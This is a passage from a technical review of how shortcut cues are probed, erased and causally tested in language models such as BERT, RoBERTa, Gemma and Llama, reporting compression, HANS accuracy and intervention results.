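A probe's accuracy is a coarse measure, because many cues are readable almost perfectly. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measure compression. Imagine sending someone the cue labels of 1,000 texts, half of which contain the cue, when the receiver already has the activations. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe, the sender transmits a first batch at full price, both sides train the probe on it, and its predictions make the next batch cheaper. A label to which the probe gave probability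 p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with 90% confidence costs 0.15 bits. Then

compression = bits needed without the probe / bits needed with it

A compression of 1 means the probe does not help. At a compression of 3.2, the 1,000 labels take about 313 bits to encode, and at 4.9 they take about 204. Compression is high if a probe can learn the cue from few examples.

A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be recognizing individual words.

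### More readable after mitigation

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, with five runs per method. The mitigation methods, which include product of experts, all make the main model learn less from examples that are easy for a weak model. Debiased focal loss does this by multiplying the loss on each example by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the weak model's probability for the right label. If b is 0.9, the example keeps a tenth of its weight at γ = 1 and a ten-thousandth at γ = 4. Confidence regularization trains the main model on another model's predictions, softened where the weak model is confident. The weak model either receives overlap features directly or is a small or poorly trained network, which should learn shortcuts without anyone specifying them.

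The table gives results for the word-overlap shortcut after training on MultiNLI. The last column is accuracy on the HANS pairs where the two sentences share words in a different order and relying on the overlap gives the wrong answer.

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Misleading HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Before NLI training | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
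| Ordinary NLI training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, small weak model | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Focal loss, small weak model | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Every mitigated model did better on HANS than the ordinary one, and overlap was also easier to read from inside the model. The two versions of focal loss with a small weak model had the highest HANS scores (74.0% and 75.3%) and the highest compression (4.9 and 4.8). For hypotheses that are an unbroken run of the premise's words, compression rose from 3.2 to 4.7 and HANS accuracy from 6.5% to 57.6%. The changes were much smaller for negation words in FEVER, where compression rose from 2.97 to at most 3.31, and accuracy on a test that cannot be solved from the claim alone rose from 56.0% to 62.2%.

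There is less evidence for the stronger claim that the better a method works, the more of the cue the model encodes. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated the gain in accuracy with the gain in compression for seven combinations of cue and dataset. The correlations range from −0.26 to 0.76, with 0.36 for overlap in MultiNLI across eight models. Each correlation is based on six to eight models, and none is individually significant by the usual two-sided test. There are also exceptions on SNLI, where confidence regularization raised HANS accuracy from 48.4% to 62.0% while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. A better-controlled comparison varies only the strength of a single method, focal loss. As γ increased from 1 to 4, overlap became steadily easier to read from the model.

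Mitigation only slightly changed how well probes could read nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is plural, and most of the changes were within the spread between runs. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that unbiased predictions are poor evidence of unbiased representations, though they add that a more readable cue is "not necessarily a bad trait".

### The reply that some cues should stay readable

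Joshi and colleagues discuss that last remark. When a cue is necessary for the right answer, the model has to represent its combination with other words. If a model represents "not good", a probe can detect that "not" was present. A model that has learned to handle negation properly should therefore encode it clearly, while a cue that is irrelevant to the answer may fade once it no longer predicts the label.

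The experiment used RoBERTa-large and tested two natural cues in MultiNLI and one planted cue. The planted cue was "!!", added to the end of the hypothesis in a quarter of the examples, 90% of which were labeled neutral. The table gives the compression for each cue. Group DRO trains a model to do well on the combination of cue and label where it performs worst.

| Training | Negation | Word overlap | Planted "!!" |
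|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Rebalanced data | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

As the reply predicts, overlap and negation stayed as readable as before or became more so, but the punctuation became much harder to read after rebalancing and Group DRO. Overlap compression varied by 0.2 to 0.5 between runs in most of Mendelson and Belinkov's models, so small differences, such as 3.5 versus 3.6, are practically the same result.

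However, product of experts and focal loss, the kinds of method that Mendelson and Belinkov mostly used, hardly changed how readable the punctuation was. Since an irrelevant cue can stay readable under these methods, the fact that overlap stayed readable in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments isn't evidence that the models needed it. The methods may stop a model from learning to use a cue without training it to discard the cue, or they may have failed to reduce reliance on the punctuation in the first place. Joshi and colleagues don't report how much each model still relied on the punctuation, which would distinguish these two explanations.

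Even after rebalancing, a probe could detect the punctuation 97.7% of the time, and the punctuation's compression of 10.2 was more than twice the highest figure for overlap. The two cues differ in form as well as necessity, since "!!" is a fixed string in a fixed place and overlap is a relation between two sentences.

Joshi and colleagues avoid that problem in an experiment on artificial data, using one cue for two tasks. The inputs are sequences of ten numbers, and the cue is the presence of the number 2. In one task the label is 1 if the first two numbers are identical, so the cue is irrelevant. In the other, the label is 1 if either the first two numbers are identical or a 2 is present, but not both, so removing the 2 always flips the label. They trained small networks while varying how strongly the cue was associated with the label. As the association weakened, the irrelevant cue became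 harder to read from the networks, but the necessary one stayed easy to read even when it did not predict the label on its own, like "isn't" in Eisenstein's balanced restaurant reviews. This is the best evidence for the reply, although the networks were tiny and the task was not language.

A probe will probably find word overlap in a model's activations whether or not the model treats matching words as a sign of entailment, because a model has to work out which words match to compare two sentences properly.

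### Deleting the cue

A more direct test is to delete information about the shortcut cue from the model's activations and see how its performance on the task changes. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to detect the cue, removes the direction in the activations that the classifier used, and repeats until no linear classifier can detect the cue. The method needs labels only for the cue.

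Joshi and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa-large models trained on data where cue and label were independent. After each round they refitted a linear classifier for the task. Overlap became hard to detect after about 300 rounds. At that point accuracy fell sharply on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, but less on average over all pairs. With negation, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly. Deleting the punctuation made no significant difference.

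This fits the idea that the model needs overlap, but the 300 rounds of deletion probably removed other information too. If each round removes one direction, they removed nearly a third of the 1,024 dimensions. Removing the same number of random directions instead would show how much of the damage comes from losing overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the directions of UNMASK's cues. LEACE removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a cue while changing the activations as little as possible. BERT's ordinary accuracy fell by about 15 points on MultiNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI, while RoBERTa's fell by only about 2 points on SNLI.

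A loss of this kind doesn't show that the cue was necessary. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain that erasure also removes task information when the cue and the label go together. Suppose the activations are just two numbers. The first is +1 if an irrelevant cue is present and −1 if not. The second is the intended evidence, +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. If the cue agrees with the label in 90% of texts, the second number also reveals the cue 90% of the time, so LEACE has to change it too:

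new evidence = evidence − 0.8 × cue

| Text | Evidence before | Evidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with cue (common) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Positive, without cue (rare) | 1 | 1.8 |
| Negative, with cue (rare) | −1 | −1.8 |
| Negative, without cue (common) | −1 | −0.2 |

The sign is still right in every row, but nine texts out of ten keep only a fifth of the evidence, and a little noise would reverse the sign. Joshi and colleagues avoided this loss by making cue and label independent before erasing. UNMASK selects cues because they are associated with a label, so BERT may have lost some of its 15 points this way.

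Sentiment is a clearer case. UNMASK's text edits had shown no reliance on words like "superb" and "terrible" in film reviews. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions of eight such cues, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2% in a single run, while most other mitigation methods changed it by less than half a point. A review containing "superb" usually has other positive words too, so erasing whatever predicts "superb" also removes much of the information about sentiment. The drop is therefore little evidence of reliance on those particular words, and it is compatible with the text edits.

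SPLICE, the method from Holstege and colleagues, erases the cue while exactly preserving the linear association between the activations and the answer. It needs labels for both the answer and the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if someone refits an ordinary linear classifier afterwards without a penalty on large weights. SPLICE therefore helps mainly when a model's later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a large language model.

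Erasure can be harmless or even useful when the cue is known to be irrelevant. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes a search for matching summaries of Swiss court cases in different languages. Erasing information about each document's language improved the search every time except once, when the results were already perfect.

### What would count as removal

The evidence that a shortcut has gone depends on which kind of cue it was.

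| Observation | If the cue is irrelevant | If the cue is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the cue | Harmless if the model ignores it | Expected |
| The answer changes when the cue changes | A fault | Often correct |
| Erasing the cue lowers accuracy, with cue and label independent | Points to a side effect of the erasure | Expected |

A compression of 4.9 for word overlap could therefore mean that the model has learned to handle overlap properly, or that mitigation left the shortcut in place. Someone who knows the intended rule can find out which with tests like HANS. If the rule is unknown, measurements inside the model cannot settle the question either. The two mail services have identical emails and labels, so they could end up with filters that have identical weights. A probe would detect "urgent" equally well in both filters, and erasing the word would lower accuracy by the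 same amount, even though it is a shortcut at only one of the services.

### Measuring use in larger models

Probing cannot show that a model uses what it encodes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment that deleted properties from a model's activations. The experiment found that how well a probe could read a property need not match how much the task depended on it. Recent studies that directly change the activations of larger models have found the same mismatch.

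*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examines how models decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people, films and places. Earlier researchers had found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that is more active for unfamiliar names, and had shown that boosting it makes the model decline. When Che and Li repeated this, the share of declined questions rose from 33% to 79%, but the boost was far larger than any activity that occurs naturally. When they set the feature to a high but natural value, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2).

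They then swapped the feature's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown names. *Installing* copies the value from the question about the unknown name into the one about the known name, and *removing* does the reverse. Each effect is given as a share of the natural difference in behavior between the two questions, so 1 would mean the feature accounts for all of that difference. They also ran a *rescue* test, in which they disturbed an earlier layer, restored the feature in a later one, and measured how much of the behavior came back. These tests need labels for the property but no intended rule.

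| What they swapped | Installed | Removed | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The single features separate known from unknown names fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.874, but they account for little of the behavior, and none of their four effects is clearly different from zero. In Llama, installing the direction reproduces most of the behavior but removing it changes almost nothing, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate for the loss. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that Llama uses the direction or that it doesn't, depending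 on the test. The only set of features that passes every test comes from a very small model and covers subject-verb agreement.

Failing to find a cue is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an intervention may miss a cue that the model encodes in other directions, in a nonlinear form or in components nobody tested. In Mishra and colleagues' physics problems, a probe for the value of the irrelevant detail in a prompt scored 0.532, close to chance, although Qwen's confidence shifted with that value. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so the activations must have carried the information in a form the probe could not read.

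Che and Li's features are not shortcuts, since a model should decline to answer when it doesn't know. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies how Qwen 2.5 recalls memorized benchmark answers, which is closer to a shortcut. Scaling certain neurons up or down strengthens or weakens this recall, which the paper calls definitive causal evidence. By Che and Li's standard, this shows that the neurons can control the recall, but it does not show that they drive it at their ordinary values.

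Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, change weights instead of activations. They take the difference between a model's weights before and after training on a task, split it into components ordered by size, and keep only the largest 5% to 20%. In all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, the accuracy gap between examples where the cue helps and examples where it misleads shrank by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The paper also reports a fivefold reduction, but 68% is about threefold. They describe the method as label-free, but they chose how much to keep using accuracy and the gap on balanced validation data, which requires both answer labels and shortcut labels.

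Trimming the update also moves a model back towards its state before training, when it had not yet learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii say they can't distinguish this effect from selective removal of the shortcut. In a test where a planted marker revealed every label, the trained model scored about 51% on balanced data, and trimming restored the original model's 87% just by undoing the training.

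These studies of larger models confirm that a model can encode a shortcut without using it. None of them measured how readable a shortcut was before and after mitigation, so they don't show whether mitigation makes shortcuts easier to read in today's models, as it did in BERT.
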